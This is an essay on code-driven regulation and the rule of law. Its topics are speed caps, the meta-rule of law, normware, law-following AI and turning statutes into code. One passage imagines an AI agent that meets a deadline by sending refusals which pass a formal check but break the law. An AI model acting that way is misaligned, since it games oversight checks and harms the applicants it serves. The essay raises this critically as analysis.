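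Diver says that code without legitimacy should not be released, "full stop". Companies have reasons to resist this demanding standard, because they profit from secrecy and predictable customers. Someone would need the authority to inspect the code and stop its release, which in Hart's terms calls for secondary rules.

### Whether an unbreakable rule is law

It seems odd to say that the driver is obeying the law by staying under 45 mph when her car cannot go faster. Fuller described law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and Ződi and Bódig agree with Brownsword that a norm guides people only if they could realistically do something else. On this view, the cap is not a legal norm for the driver, although the statute that authorises it and the court order that imposes it are legal norms. The cap is like handcuffs, which are not themselves a law, though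 an officer may use them lawfully or unlawfully.

Being able to disobey a rule is different from being able to contest it. A parking rule that no court may hear complaints about is still rule by law, even if drivers can easily break it. If a driver cannot get around the cap but can ask a judge to remove it, correct the map or compensate her for a faulty device, she has less freedom on the road, but the people who control the device still answer to law. Losing the ability to contest a rule is therefore much worse for the rule of law than losing the ability to break it.

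Breaking a rule is one way to get it before a court. A driver who speeds to a hospital and contests the ticket lets a judge decide what counts as an emergency. Ződi and Bódig accept that where code leaves little room to break rules, courts lose some of their ability to shape the law. A legal order that makes a rule impossible to break should therefore give people another way to bring a case, such as a right to challenge the speed limit on the map without first exceeding it.

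### The case against novelty

William Lucy, a legal philosopher, has written of the "death of law". He argues that modern law treats people as abstract equals, judges them by general standards and accepts only a few kinds of excuse, while technological management does none of these things. Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig think that Lucy, Brownsword and Hildebrandt have noticed something important but exaggerated how new it is.

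They point out that rules have always relied on physical surroundings. Walls, guard posts and locked doors also prevent conduct, and nobody bothers to forbid what a wall already makes impractical. The speed cap has precedents too. Land Line notes that commercial trucks have for years had simple governors that hold them to a fixed top speed. Law has continued to function despite these devices.

Ződi and Bódig mainly argue that norms move from one group of people to another. When the golf club buys its new carts, rules for whoever controls the settings replace the rule for members. Virginia's scheme fits this description well, since it specifies what manufacturers must build and what officials must certify. Ződi and Bódig conclude that any form of regulation is normative for some people and non-normative for others, and that the basic concepts of law would break down only if nobody were responsible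 for what the technology does to people. Lucy answers that systems which learn from data may eventually leave even the designers with no role, but Ződi and Bódig regard this as hypothetical.

They also object to the picture of law that makes code look so alien. Lawyers tend to think of crime, negligence and contract, where the law mostly tells people what to avoid and courts deal with the results. But much of modern law, including building codes, vehicle standards and professional qualifications, tells people what they must do, often step by step, and aims to prevent disputes. States have produced such rules in large numbers since the 1960s and 1970s. These rules are easy to turn into checklists and then into software. Governments that face constant demands for regulation and never have enough inspectors will naturally be tempted to automate them. On this account, the speed cap continues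 a trend that began well before the internet.

Ződi and Bódig worry about where the trend leads on online platforms, where companies write the rules, build them into code and seldom face a regulator or a judge. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms handle complaints and give reasons, but it lets them decide much of what their users may say. Ződi and Bódig advise spending less effort on new concepts and more on designing institutions.

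The speed cap does not require a new theory of law, but it differs from a wall in one respect. A wall contains no information about the law that could be wrong, and neither does the old truck governor, which holds to one speed everywhere. The GPS device looks up the legal limit for each road, and its data can be wrong. An update to the map could also change the rule for thousands of drivers overnight without any change they can see. An electronic lock with a list of authorised people raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. These differences are mostly practical, and they make a breach much harder to detect.

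### The legal singularity

By contrast, Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie think law leaves too much open. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), they look forward to a time when law is "functionally complete", so that practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. Markou's *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026) reconstructs their argument in four steps before attacking it.

They argue first that uncertainty is harmful because it lets powerful people exploit vague rules, makes legal advice too expensive for most of those who need it, and allows outcomes to depend on wealth. If so, a legal order without uncertainty would be fairer as well as quicker, because everyone could know the law and officials would have less room for arbitrary decisions. They then argue that computers can remove this uncertainty. In one area of US federal tax law, the economic substance doctrine, their own models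 predict outcomes with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Applied to driving, the idea might mean replacing the sign with a speed calculated for the particular car, bend and weather, which the driver would know before she reached the bend.

Some critics of computational law say that legal reasoning has a quality that no computation can capture. Aidid and Alarie find this elitist, since it celebrates the skill of lawyers and judges at the expense of people whose liberty or property is at stake. They cite studies of US federal courts in which traditional reasoning produced predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. They add that computational law, like traditional law, relies on established rules and facts. Other critics fear that law will become less predictable and less universal. Aidid and Alarie reply that ordinary people have never been able to predict the law, and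 that it already treats people differently through tax bands and varying standards of care.

This is a serious challenge to Hildebrandt and Diver. A driver who cannot afford a lawyer benefits little from the open texture of legal language. Markou concedes that present legal systems are slow, costly and unequal, and that the poorest people suffer most as a result. But he says that prediction would replace law with something else rather than perfect it.

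Markou's argument relies on a distinction from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People revise some expectations when events contradict them, and keep others. If a traffic engineer forecasts that cars will average 45 mph on a road and they average 60, she changes the forecast. If the speed limit is 45 and everyone drives at 60, the limit is still 45 and everyone is breaking it. Luhmann calls the first expectation cognitive and the second normative. Law consists of normative expectations, and it needs time and procedure both to maintain them and to change them deliberately. When a system continually adjusts its directives to incoming data, the directives function as forecasts. Such a system would eliminate procedures such as hearings, reasons, appeals and simple delay, which Markou calls "structured friction". He holds that this friction is the form law takes, while others see it as a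 drawback worth accepting.

He also denies that prediction removes discretion. Someone still chooses which facts the system uses, which past cases it learns from, where the thresholds lie and what happens to cases that don't fit. These decisions would move from officials and judges to designers and procurement teams, whom courts find much harder to reach.

Markou draws six design principles from this:

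- People must be able to challenge the categories and thresholds in a system as well as its individual outputs.
- An output may prompt an official to give reasons but may not replace them.
- Procedures should keep enough time for people to object.
- Detecting a breach, deciding on it and enforcing the decision should remain separate steps.
- The public should have a say in how designers choose what to measure.
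- People should be able to describe their situation in their own words, even where the system has no category for it.

The separation of steps leads him to propose a "right to a second system". If an automated classification goes against someone, a different body should review it using a different system, because running the same model again only repeats the original process and doesn't count as an appeal.

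Markou's argument about friction is weaker than his argument about discretion. Under Luhmann's definition of law, the singularity is not law, but Aidid and Alarie could accept that and say they have found something better. Markou admits that this would be a debate worth having. His argument about discretion doesn't depend on how law is defined. If the personalised speed limit on a wet bend reflects a trade-off between safety and journey times, someone has made that trade-off, and the driver has as much reason to question it as she had to question the sign. There is also a practical problem, because a model that predicts judgments learns from judges' decisions. If its predictions replaced those decisions, it would have nothing new to learn from except its own output.

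### What language models change

Some of these objections assume a rule-based system and apply less well to language models. They include Diver's objection that software rules have hard edges and a closed list of circumstances, and Hildebrandt's that programmers must remove every ambiguity. A driver could tell a model connected to the speed cap that her passenger is bleeding, and the model could respond sensibly even though nobody had written a rule for that case. The student could likewise explain her exams to the library's system.

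Hildebrandt anticipated part of this reply when she considered machine-learning systems that feed into code. Someone still has to specify what the code does with their output. The driver can now give the model any explanation, but the system's response is still rigid, because the code can only lift the cap or leave it in place, and a designer has already decided how far it can lift and for how long.

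Flexibility also makes rules less predictable. A driver who gets three overrides a month knows she can use them. If she has to persuade a model instead, she can't be sure of the result, and a second driver with the same story may get a different answer, which is a failure of congruence in Fuller's sense. People would also learn which stories work. Hildebrandt quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of this familiar problem: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Once drivers learned that "my passenger is bleeding" worked, it would probably become less reliable evidence of an emergency.

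Another objection, from Markou, is that machine learning can imitate how courts correct errors but not how they extend old precedents to new situations. He cites Reuben Binns's remark that new data adds to a model without overruling it, whereas one judgment can overturn a whole line of cases. This fairly describes systems that predict outcomes from past cases, but it fits language models less well. A language model can draft an argument for extending a precedent or departing from it, and can take account of a new judgment as soon as someone includes it in its instructions. It lacks the authority to make its new reading binding on others, and greater ability would not give it that authority.

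The objections to software rules that do not depend on rigidity apply at least as strongly to language models. A language model is harder to inspect than a list of conditions, can act just as quickly, and is usually controlled by a private company. A single model may also serve many public bodies, so one misreading of a rule can affect all of them. Markou says his criticism would apply even to a perfectly calibrated and transparent system. Hildebrandt (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law*, proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would require developers, lawyers and the people subject to the systems' decisions to argue over the design.

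None of this helps the driver much while her passenger is bleeding. If the model denies her request, she can't wait for a second system or a court. A plain override button would serve her better than a more intelligent device, as long as the button keeps a record and isn't limited to three uses. She could drive to the hospital and explain herself to a judge afterwards, as she would have done with the sign.

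## The meta-rule of law

A statute can require an override button on a speed limiter, a record of each time the driver presses it, and a way to put that record before a judge, but engineers may not comply. Pompeu Casanovas would also express such protections in a language that software can process, so that a program can check for them while it runs. This is the meta-rule of law in the strict sense. In the wider sense, the term covers rules about how people make and change digital rules, such as who may edit the speed limiter's map. The strict sense is more original, but it depends heavily on the wider one.

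### Rights written for machines

The idea grew out of the sale of music and films. In the early 1990s Mark Stefik, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC laboratory, developed a language for stating what a customer may do with a digital file. Such languages, known as *rights expression languages*, have a fixed grammar and vocabulary for permitting, forbidding or requiring particular uses. They state the rights, and separate software has to enforce them.

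Casanovas (2015), in *Conceptualisation of Rights and Meta-Rule of Law for the Web of Data*, describes how customers got round one system of enforcement. Apple's iTunes deleted a rented film thirty days after the download, or twenty-four hours after the customer started watching. Some people set their computer's clock about twenty years ahead, rented a film, started it and put the clock back. The software applied its rule correctly but to a false date, so they could keep the film for twenty years. Apple later fixed the flaw.

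Companies designed many digital rights languages to enforce their own policies, and these languages tended to favour the companies. People may normally do whatever the law does not forbid, but customers of a closed content-protection system may do only what the licence expressly allows. Renato Iannella and others developed the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) as an alternative that anyone could use and adapt. It sorts rules into permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each rule links a person, an action, a resource and a condition. For example, a permission might allow a newspaper to print a photograph until December, provided that it credits the photographer.

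Casanovas was interested in what such languages could do for the *web of data*, the databases that their owners publish in a structured form so that programs can find and combine them. If each database carried its own terms of use, a program could read them before accessing the data. But a 2014 survey that he cites found machine-readable licence terms for just under 10 per cent of datasets.

Casanovas also saw that a language for stating rules does not make the rules good. ODRL groups its permissions, prohibitions and duties under the heading "Rule", and he warned that "nothing guarantees that Rule work in a democratic way". An agency could use ODRL to forbid applicants from seeing their own files. He proposed the meta-rule of law to fill this gap. By analogy with the rule of law, it would subject power exercised through data to well-defined metadata (data about data, such as terms of use).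 Taken literally, this proposal is not enough, because Apple's rental terms were well defined. He accepted that nobody could take the legality of such rules for granted, and he looked to institutions outside the code to supply it.

### Three later definitions

In their chapter *Legal Linked Data Ecosystems and the Rule of Law*, Poblet, Casanovas and Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel (2019) divided the task in two. The first part, which they call the meta-rule of law, is to embed the principles of the rule of law, including fundamental rights, in the languages of the web. The second is to encourage the social conditions that would make those principles work. They call the result a *socio-legal ecosystem*, which includes the people, institutions and software through which a set of rules takes effect. Publishing a law on an official website does not create one. For instance, the housing benefit tenant's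 council might install a flawless machine-readable right of appeal, but it would achieve little if no adviser in the town had heard of it.

Casanovas, de Koker and Hashmi (2022), in *Law, Socio-Legal Governance, the Internet of Things, and Industry 4.0*, gave the term a geographical meaning as well. They read the Greek *meta* as "beyond", and their main aim was to extend the protections of the rule of law beyond the nation state. They also included many technologies, such as machine learning, augmented reality and digital twins (virtual copies of physical things), wherever these help to build rights into a platform, which makes the term broad enough to cover almost any software built with good intentions.

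*Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems* (Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, keeping to the strict sense in which the principles have been expressed in formal terms. It distinguishes this from *meta-regulation*, meaning rules for developing and reviewing policies, such as a requirement to consult the people affected. It describes its own principles as "not rules about rules, but through rules". For example, requiring the council to consult tenants before changing its software would be meta-regulation, while a line in the software that blocks any refusal without an appeal route would belong to the meta-rule of law.

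The strict and wider senses overlap. A line of code that blocks certain refusals is also a rule about what the council's other rules may produce, much like one of Hart's secondary rules. In 2022 Casanovas and his co-authors themselves described the metarule of law as principles governing "humans and programs, rights and languages", which is close to the wider sense. In practice, the useful distinction is that a computer can process the strict kind of principle, while the wider kind may exist only on paper and still determine what the computer does.

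### The regulatory quadrant

Anyone who wants to formalise principles must first find them. Poblet and her co-authors sort the sources into four groups by how strongly the norms bind people and how far they rest on dialogue, such as negotiation and agreement. Each group has its own kind of compliance and contributes a different quality to the whole. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the council.

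| Source | Kind of compliance | Quality it contributes | Example for the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard law: statutes, regulations, case law | Abidance | Enforceability | The statutory income limit |
| Policy: plans that a public body or company adopts | Conformance | Efficiency | A target of deciding claims within three weeks |
| Soft law: non-binding standards and guidelines | Accordance | Effectiveness | A national guide to writing clear letters |
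| Ethics: values and principles | Congruence | Fairness | Officers should not pry more than they need to |

The separate words for compliance help programmers distinguish targets from hard law. If a programmer coded the three-week target as hard law, the software might cancel a valid decision because an officer made it on day twenty-two. The paper acknowledges that the groups overlap in practice, and that a company's policy can bind people more tightly than some statutes do.

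The quadrant works better as a checklist than as a way to settle conflicts. Suppose the three-week target leaves an officer no time to ask the tenant about her brother's loan. The quadrant shows that efficiency and fairness conflict, but someone still has to decide which should take priority.

### Validity by degrees

Lawyers usually call a norm valid if it belongs to the legal system, for example because parliament enacted it properly. Poblet and her co-authors call this *positive validity* and add three other kinds. *Formal validity* concerns how the rules fit together once written in a computer language. *Composite validity* considers official norms together with policies, negotiated standards and ethics. *Ecological validity* depends on whether the rules have become established among the people and programs that are supposed to follow them.

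A set of rules can have one kind of validity without another. The council's coded rules might be formally valid, because they contain no contradictions, but use last year's income limit and so no longer match the law in force. Or the right of appeal might be sound in both the statute and the code, but hardly anyone uses it because the web page is incomprehensible. By 2025 Casanovas and colleagues had rearranged the list, adding *empirical validity*, which a set of rules has when measured compliance passes a chosen threshold, and treating ecological validity as the joint product of the other four.

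Degrees make sense for a whole legal order, since a country whose agencies ignore half of all court rulings has less of the rule of law than one whose agencies ignore none. They work badly for an individual refusal. The tenant wants to know whether the council was entitled to turn her down, and she could not learn that from a score of 0.8. Casanovas and his co-authors avoid part of this difficulty by applying their idea of validity to the whole regulatory system and not to single norms. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and if the final score is some kind of average, high marks for efficiency could offset low marks for fairness. A council might then pass while consistently wronging a small group of tenants. In 2019 Casanovas and his co-authors had made only a preliminary attempt at such an indicator.

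### What a legal rule language has to express

ODRL was a good fit for licences, but statutes are harder. Poblet and her co-authors summarise the requirements for legal rule languages that Thomas Gordon, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo drew up in 2009. One is *isomorphism*, a one-to-one match between each formal rule and a unit of the legal text. With this match, a reader can trace the program's conclusion back to the words of the statute, and a programmer can see what to change when parliament amends a section.

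Another is *defeasibility*, meaning a conclusion holds unless something defeats it. "Money received counts as income" might be true in general, but "a loan does not count" defeats it for the brother's money. When two rules conflict, lawyers traditionally prefer the more specific to the more general, the higher authority to the lower, and the later to the earlier. A program can follow these principles only if it has a record of each rule's scope, rank and date.

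Changes to the rules over time also cause problems. If the income limit rises in April and the tenant's claim concerns March, the program still needs the March limit, so the council can't simply overwrite it. The law also distinguishes between repealing a rule for the future and annulling it as if it had never existed. Last year's refusals normally stand after a repeal, but the council may have to reopen them after an annulment, so its software has to distinguish between the two.

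Gordon and his co-authors found no language that met all their requirements. LegalRuleML, a later standard, can record competing interpretations of a provision, and its designers treat the legal text as the only binding version. Even so, Poblet and her co-authors object that statutes do not translate directly into formal languages, because people also work out the meaning of a rule as they use it. Two lawyers who disagree about "income" could write two different formal rules, each matched to the same section of the statute. A reader could trace both rules to their source without being able to tell which was right. Governments that publish official code alongside their legislation, a practice called Rules as Code, face the same problem.

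### By design and through design

In *compliance by design*, engineers build a legal requirement into a system from the start, as with the speed cap. Casanovas prefers compliance *through* design, in which software does some of the checking but people interpret the law beforehand and monitor the results. The design has to cover the organisation around the software, including the roles of lawyers, officials and users. A program that holds back a doubtful refusal and sends it to an officer would be an example.

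This preference partly addresses Hildebrandt's complaint that code leaves no separate stage for interpretation. In 2022 Casanovas and colleagues criticised the consultancy Gartner for predicting that machine-readable legislation would eliminate room for interpretation. They thought such predictions were part of the problem and insisted that human intervention "is always needed at several stages".

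They also accept that compliance may be partial, with agreed thresholds for how much is enough. This may be sensible for a factory's quality standards, but it is harder to accept for procedural rights, since a council that includes appeal information in 98 per cent of its refusals leaves two in every hundred refused tenants without it.

### A refusal that cancels itself

Suppose the council writes its policy on applicants' bank statements in a language like ODRL:

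- *Permission.* A benefits officer may read an applicant's statements in order to decide her claim.
- *Prohibition.* Nobody may distribute the statements outside the benefits office.
- *Duty.* The council must delete the statements six months after the claim closes.

The council would need few new terms for this, since the ODRL vocabulary that Casanovas lists already includes "read", "distribute" and "delete". The software can compare each attempt to open a file with the officer's role and the status of the claim. But none of these rules protects the tenant from a bad refusal, and the vocabulary has no word for refusing a benefit. The council therefore adds a higher rule, which says that a refusal is void if it lacks notice, reasons or an appeal route. In logical notation, for any refusal *r*:

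void(*r*) ← refusal(*r*) ∧ ¬(notice(*r*) ∧ reasons(*r*) ∧ appeal(*r*))

The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The rule has to take priority over the ordinary rule that lets an officer refuse anyone whose income is above the limit. Otherwise the program would derive both that the refusal stands and that it is void, with no way to resolve the contradiction.

An officer now enters a refusal. The program checks for a letter linked to the claim, reasons in that letter, and the address of a tribunal with a deadline for appealing. If the address is missing, the program marks the refusal void and returns the claim to the queue. This could leave the tenant worse off, because she still has no help with her rent and no longer has a decision to appeal against. The council needs another rule that sets a deadline for a new decision or provides for payments in the meantime.

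The program can test some things about the refusal and not others:

| Requirement | What a program can test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The log shows a letter to the address on file | Whether the log is right and the letter reached her |
| Reasons | The letter cites a rule in force and the income figure used | Whether it answers her point about the loan |
| Appeal route | The letter gives a tribunal's address and a future deadline | Whether she can realistically use it |
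| Proportionate use of data | The officer opened statements only for the permitted dates | Whether reading three months of her spending was justified |

The gap in the first row is factual. If the software logs each letter before printing it, a day with a broken printer will leave records of letters that were never printed, just as a wrong clock produced twenty-year film rentals. Evidence from outside the system, such as a postal receipt, would help, which is the practical lesson of the circularity argument.

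Better evidence would not, however, settle whether the reasons were adequate or the search was proportionate. "Your income is above the limit" passes the formal test but ignores everything the tenant said. If the council also required the letter to mention each document she sent, a hurried officer would mention the brother's letter without dealing with it. The reasons have to be judged against what was in dispute. Proportionality depends on how much weight privacy deserves against fraud prevention, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that.

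A language model could detect from the file that the refusal never deals with the loan, and it might do this well. The council would be foolish to ignore such a finding, but it would be a judgement that the council or the tenant could reasonably dispute, unlike a finding that an address is missing.

Those who made the proposal concede most of this. In 2019 Poblet and her colleagues wrote that principles and values "cannot be fully modelled and embedded into computer systems". Casanovas and colleagues later considered a factory that must respect its workers' employment rights and not discriminate against them, and concluded that programmers could formalise such duties only in part.

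That leaves a modest but still worthwhile version of the meta-rule of law, a minimum that machines can check. If someone mistakenly deletes the appeal paragraph from the council's template, thousands of tenants may receive the faulty letter, and those who don't know they can appeal are unlikely to complain that they weren't told. The higher rule would catch the error at the first letter. The risk is that officials start to treat passing the check as proof that the refusal was lawful.

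### Who writes the higher rule

Suppose the council's own staff maintain the software and a backlog builds up. A manager changes the definition of reasons(*r*) so that a two-digit code is enough. The higher rule is unchanged, but every refusal now passes. The tenant's protection therefore depends on who controls the definitions as well as the rule, and that is a question for the meta-rule of law in its wider sense.

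The texts contain little about the foundations of power and authority. Poblet and her co-authors argue that on the web of data legality also comes "from the grassroots", through the interaction of people, organisations and artificial agents that respect the rule of law. In their 2022 article, Casanovas and colleagues set aside the question of foundations, which they call "the problem of sovereignty". This is an awkward omission from a theory about restraining power. For example, the companies that wrote rights expression languages also decided which rights customers could have.

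A workable answer might let the council propose changes to the higher rule but require a tribunal or an independent regulator to approve them. Everyone could read the earlier versions, and a court could strike down a change. Software could enforce some of this, for instance by rejecting any edit that lacks the regulator's digital signature. Someone would still have to issue the signatures and decide what happens if the regulator abuses them. Adding more code would only raise the same question of who controls it, so final authority has to rest with an institution that people obey for reasons outside the software.

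Working across borders makes authorship even harder. Poblet and her co-authors want a global lingua franca for the rule of law. Yet they point out that Europe treats privacy and data protection as fundamental rights and the United States does not, and that common-law and civil-law countries understand the rule of law differently. Whoever wrote a single formal rule on privacy would have to choose between these positions. If each country wrote its own version, the result would be useful, but much closer to national law in a new notation than to a rule of law "beyond" the state.

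### What anyone has tested

The main practical trial is in OPTIMAI, a European Union project that aims to reduce defects in manufacturing. Its three pilots involve sensors that check quality on the production line, augmented-reality glasses for adjusting the line, and digital twins that simulate production. Casanovas and colleagues proposed adding a "normative loop" that would check legal and ethical compliance as the system runs. They describe their model as still under test and give no results. They say that, to their knowledge, no legal system yet fully works this way.

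The theory is still developing too. Casanovas's *From AI Risks to Legal and Ethical AI Governance* presents a new four-dimensional framework as the first step towards a general model. After a decade of work, the proposal has a rich vocabulary but little evidence that it protects anyone. Some of its components, such as ODRL, are in use, but that shows only that people can write permissions and duties for machines, not that a higher rule can restrain the organisation that runs the machine.

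A factory is also a fairly easy test, because the manufacturer and its engineers both want fewer defects and sensors can measure many of them. A council and a tenant may want opposite things, and sensors can't detect whether a refusal is unfair.

The council could test the higher rule more rigorously by running it on a thousand old refusals that went to appeal. It would count how many refusals the rule would have stopped, both among those the tribunal overturned and among the sound ones. If most of the overturned refusals were due to misjudged facts, such as the status of a loan, the rule could work perfectly and still catch very few. The council should also sample refusals that nobody appealed, because the first group would exclude tenants who never learned of their right to appeal.

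### Normware

Giovanni Sileno, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, starts by assuming that such rules will probably fail. In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), he answers Hildebrandt by asking whether designers could deliberately separate enactment, interpretation and application, which code tends to merge. He proposes *normware* as a third level of computing alongside hardware and software. In the simplest sense, normware is computational artefacts that specify norms, such as a policy on who may open a file, but he also includes the processes through which people and programs guide one another's behaviour.

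Normware is worth treating as a separate level because ordinary programs are an awkward way to state norms. Many are lists of instructions that the machine carries out in order, and such lists can't directly express a prohibition. A *declarative* program states conditions that the outcome must satisfy, including things that should not occur, and can rank them in case they conflict. The council's higher rule is declarative. Normware also has to define the terms its norms use. An income limit can't be applied without a norm on what counts as income, and the tenant's whole dispute is about that norm.

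Sileno considers whether principles of justice, such as proportionality, could be written as meta-rules, and calls the hope that this would solve the problem "naive" computational justice, for two reasons. First, nobody can be sure that a formalisation is right, because people disagree about what they are trying to formalise, as debates about human rights show. Second, a program can serve a policy's aims only if they are stated in full, and politicians often have good reason not to do this. For example, a minister may want a benefit to look generous but cost little, and is unlikely to put both goals in the specification.

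Casanovas's version avoids the charge of naivety because it is partial and supervised by humans. Sileno's alternative emphasizes that designers should assume any part of the system may be wrong and build in points where people with the proper authority can intervene. People must be able to appeal against an algorithmic decision, and courts must be able to quash or overrule it.

Suppose the tribunal rules that a loan from a relative is not income. The council's higher rule ensured that the tenant knew about the appeal, but it doesn't require any change to the system after the ruling. The council may pay her and leave the calculator unchanged, so that it makes the same mistake with the next tenant. Sileno's approach would give the ruling a defined route into the system, where it could suspend the faulty rule and flag earlier refusals that relied on it. Someone must still decide who may use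 that route and for what. Sileno puts this problem of authority at the centre, describing the task as one of governance.

### AI agents that obey the law

Formal rules are less suited to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, begin with a definition from American defence research, under which a system is automated if its rules permit no deviation, and autonomous if it can devise and choose between courses of action within the limits of what someone has delegated to it. By this definition, the council's calculator is automated, while an agent that gathers documents, writes to employers and drafts decisions is autonomous to some degree.

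Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear four hundred claims by Friday. The agent could refuse every applicant who left out a document, in a letter that gives notice, reasons and an appeal route. These letters would satisfy the higher rule even if the law required the council to ask for the missing documents first.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. Language models can already read laws and reason about them, so developers could train agents to follow a broad set of laws as written instead of relying on programmers to translate statutes into code. Such an agent might tell the manager that it has to request the documents before it can refuse anyone. That would be a real advance on checking fields in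 a letter, and the approach removes much of the need for isomorphism and related formal methods.

It also gives up the transparency that made the formal check attractive. Anyone who knows the notation can read the council's higher rule and see that a letter without an appeal route will fail, but the council has to infer an agent's respect for the law from tests. The agent may also be wrong about the law, or face a question that the courts have not settled. If it treats its own reading of "income" as the law, it decides a question that belongs to the tribunal, and does so without a hearing.

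Obedience has a further limit, familiar from rule by law. If parliament validly abolishes housing appeals, a law-following agent will reliably send out refusals without an appeal route. O'Keefe and his co-authors also want agents to obey core constitutional law, which helps in countries whose constitution protects access to a court. The council's higher rule would keep blocking those refusals until someone with the authority to change it did so.

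The two approaches could work together. A formal check could stop any letter that lacks an appeal route, and an agent could warn the officer that a draft ignores the brother's loan. If the officer sends the letter anyway, the tenant still needs a tribunal to decide whether the loan was income, and the council's software has to accept the tribunal's decision.

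## Turning statutes into software

Suppose the tenant wins her appeal, and parliament then amends the housing scheme to settle how it treats loans. The new provision is short:

> (1) A tenant is entitled to housing benefit for any month in which her income does not exceed £1,500.
>
> (2) Money she receives counts as income, except a loan that she has to repay within a reasonable time.
>
> (3) A tenant whose income rises above the limit remains entitled for one month after the rise.

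The council asks a programmer to put this into its benefits software. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (2022), the French computer scientist Denis Merigoux observes that the computers running such software do no legal reasoning, so the programmer must capture both the letter and the intent of the law.

### Coding a short provision

A simplified version of the program might look like this. The numbers mark points where the programmer makes a legal choice.

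```
loan_ignored = written_agreement and months_to_repay <= 12   # 1, 2
income       = weekly_wage * 52 / 12                         # 3
if not loan_ignored: income = income + loan
over_limit   = round_down(income) > 1500                     # 4
run_on_end   = add_one_month(date_of_rise, round = up)       # 5
if date <= run_on_end: entitled = yes                        # 6
else:                  entitled = not over_limit
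```

The tenant's brother expects his money back, but they put nothing in writing. English courts usually presume that close relatives do not intend their arrangements to be legally binding, so one lawyer might argue that she does not "have to" repay him. Another would reply that parliament had exactly such family loans in mind. The programmer needs a field for the form, so he asks whether there is a written agreement (choice 1). This is a harsh interpretation of the statute, and he may have chosen it only because a tick-box is easy to program. He also needs a number for "a reasonable time" and picks twelve months (choice 2). He could have sent every loan to an officer instead, which would have kept the standard but slowed the claims.

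The tenant earns £346.20 a week. On the most literal reading, she is under the limit in months with four paydays, when she receives £1,384.80, and over it in months with five, when she receives £1,731. The programmer wants a steady figure, so he converts her wage to a monthly average of £1,500.20 (choice 3). That is 20 pence over the limit, and she qualifies only because the program drops the pence before comparing the figures (choice 4). If he had multiplied her weekly wage by 4.33, a common shortcut for the number of weeks in a month, he would have got £1,499.05, which is under the limit.

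Suppose another tenant's wage rises well above the limit on 31 January. There is no 31 February, so her extra month could end on 28 February or 1 March. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux point out in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) that one standard method of computing dates gives 3 March. The programmer rounds up to 1 March (choice 5).

During that extra month, subsection 1 excludes her but subsection 3 protects her. A human reader sees that subsection 3 is an exception, but the programmer has to decide which condition to check first (choice 6). His code also doesn't count earlier extra months, so she gets another every time her income falls and rises again, though Parliament may have meant her to have only one.

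Finally, he tests the program on twenty invented tenants. He works out by hand what each should get, and the program agrees every time. But he used the same reading of the statute for both the program and the hand calculations, so the test can reveal programming errors but not errors in that reading. Deciding who works out the correct answers is the seventh legal choice, and it is easy to overlook.

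A lawyer might have made the same choices, but an official who settled on twelve months would normally put that in written guidance, where the tenant's adviser could find it and object.

### Experiments with human coders

A speed limit should be much easier to code, since both the limit and the driver's speed are numbers. The American researchers Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this with 52 programmers. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, they fitted a car with a sensor and recorded its speed on a real journey. Each programmer then independently wrote software to find violations in the recording and issue mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

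Much of this disagreement came from a question that the law had never needed to answer. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, but a sensor takes them continuously. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that the programmers had to decide whether each reading was a separate offence or whether consecutive readings made up a single one. Results varied less, but still varied, among programmers who worked from a detailed specification that had been through legal review.

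Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites an Australian experiment whose participants, unlike the programmers, had legal training. They still coded parts of the Copyright Act differently unless they had settled the main terms together beforehand. Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley ran the experiment over two weeks in late 2020. In the first week, three research assistants separately encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement, including those for research or study and for reporting the news. In the second, they held a two-hour meeting to agree on their terms, then separately encoded three other sections of the Act.

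Witt and her colleagues measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders shared. They then removed superficial differences, such as tense and the spelling of names, and measured again.

| Average overlap between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

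These figures are rough because there were only three coders and the sections changed each week. The tidying also shows that many of the differences in week 1 were only about names, but some of the others mattered legally. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in judging whether a use is fair, and one coder entered them as plain facts rather than as matters the decision-maker must consider.

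Agreement among the coders would not have proved them right, either. If all three had treated "research" and "study" as a single concept, they would have agreed more, but their interpretation would have been further from the case law.

### Catala

Merigoux and his colleagues designed a programming language, Catala, to make such choices easier for lawyers to see. The programmer writes the code for each article of law next to its text, so a lawyer can check the two together. *Catala* (2022), a paper in the bulletin of the French computing society, contrasts this with the program that calculates French income tax. The paper argues that only the person who wrote a line of that program can work out which article of law it is supposed to represent.

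Catala also follows the usual pattern of a statute, stating a general rule and then its exceptions. Subsection 3 of the tenant's provision would appear in the code as an exception to subsection 1, so its effect would not depend on which condition the program checks first. If a calculation produces a date that does not exist, the program stops with an error unless someone has specified which way to round, so the choice has to be deliberate.

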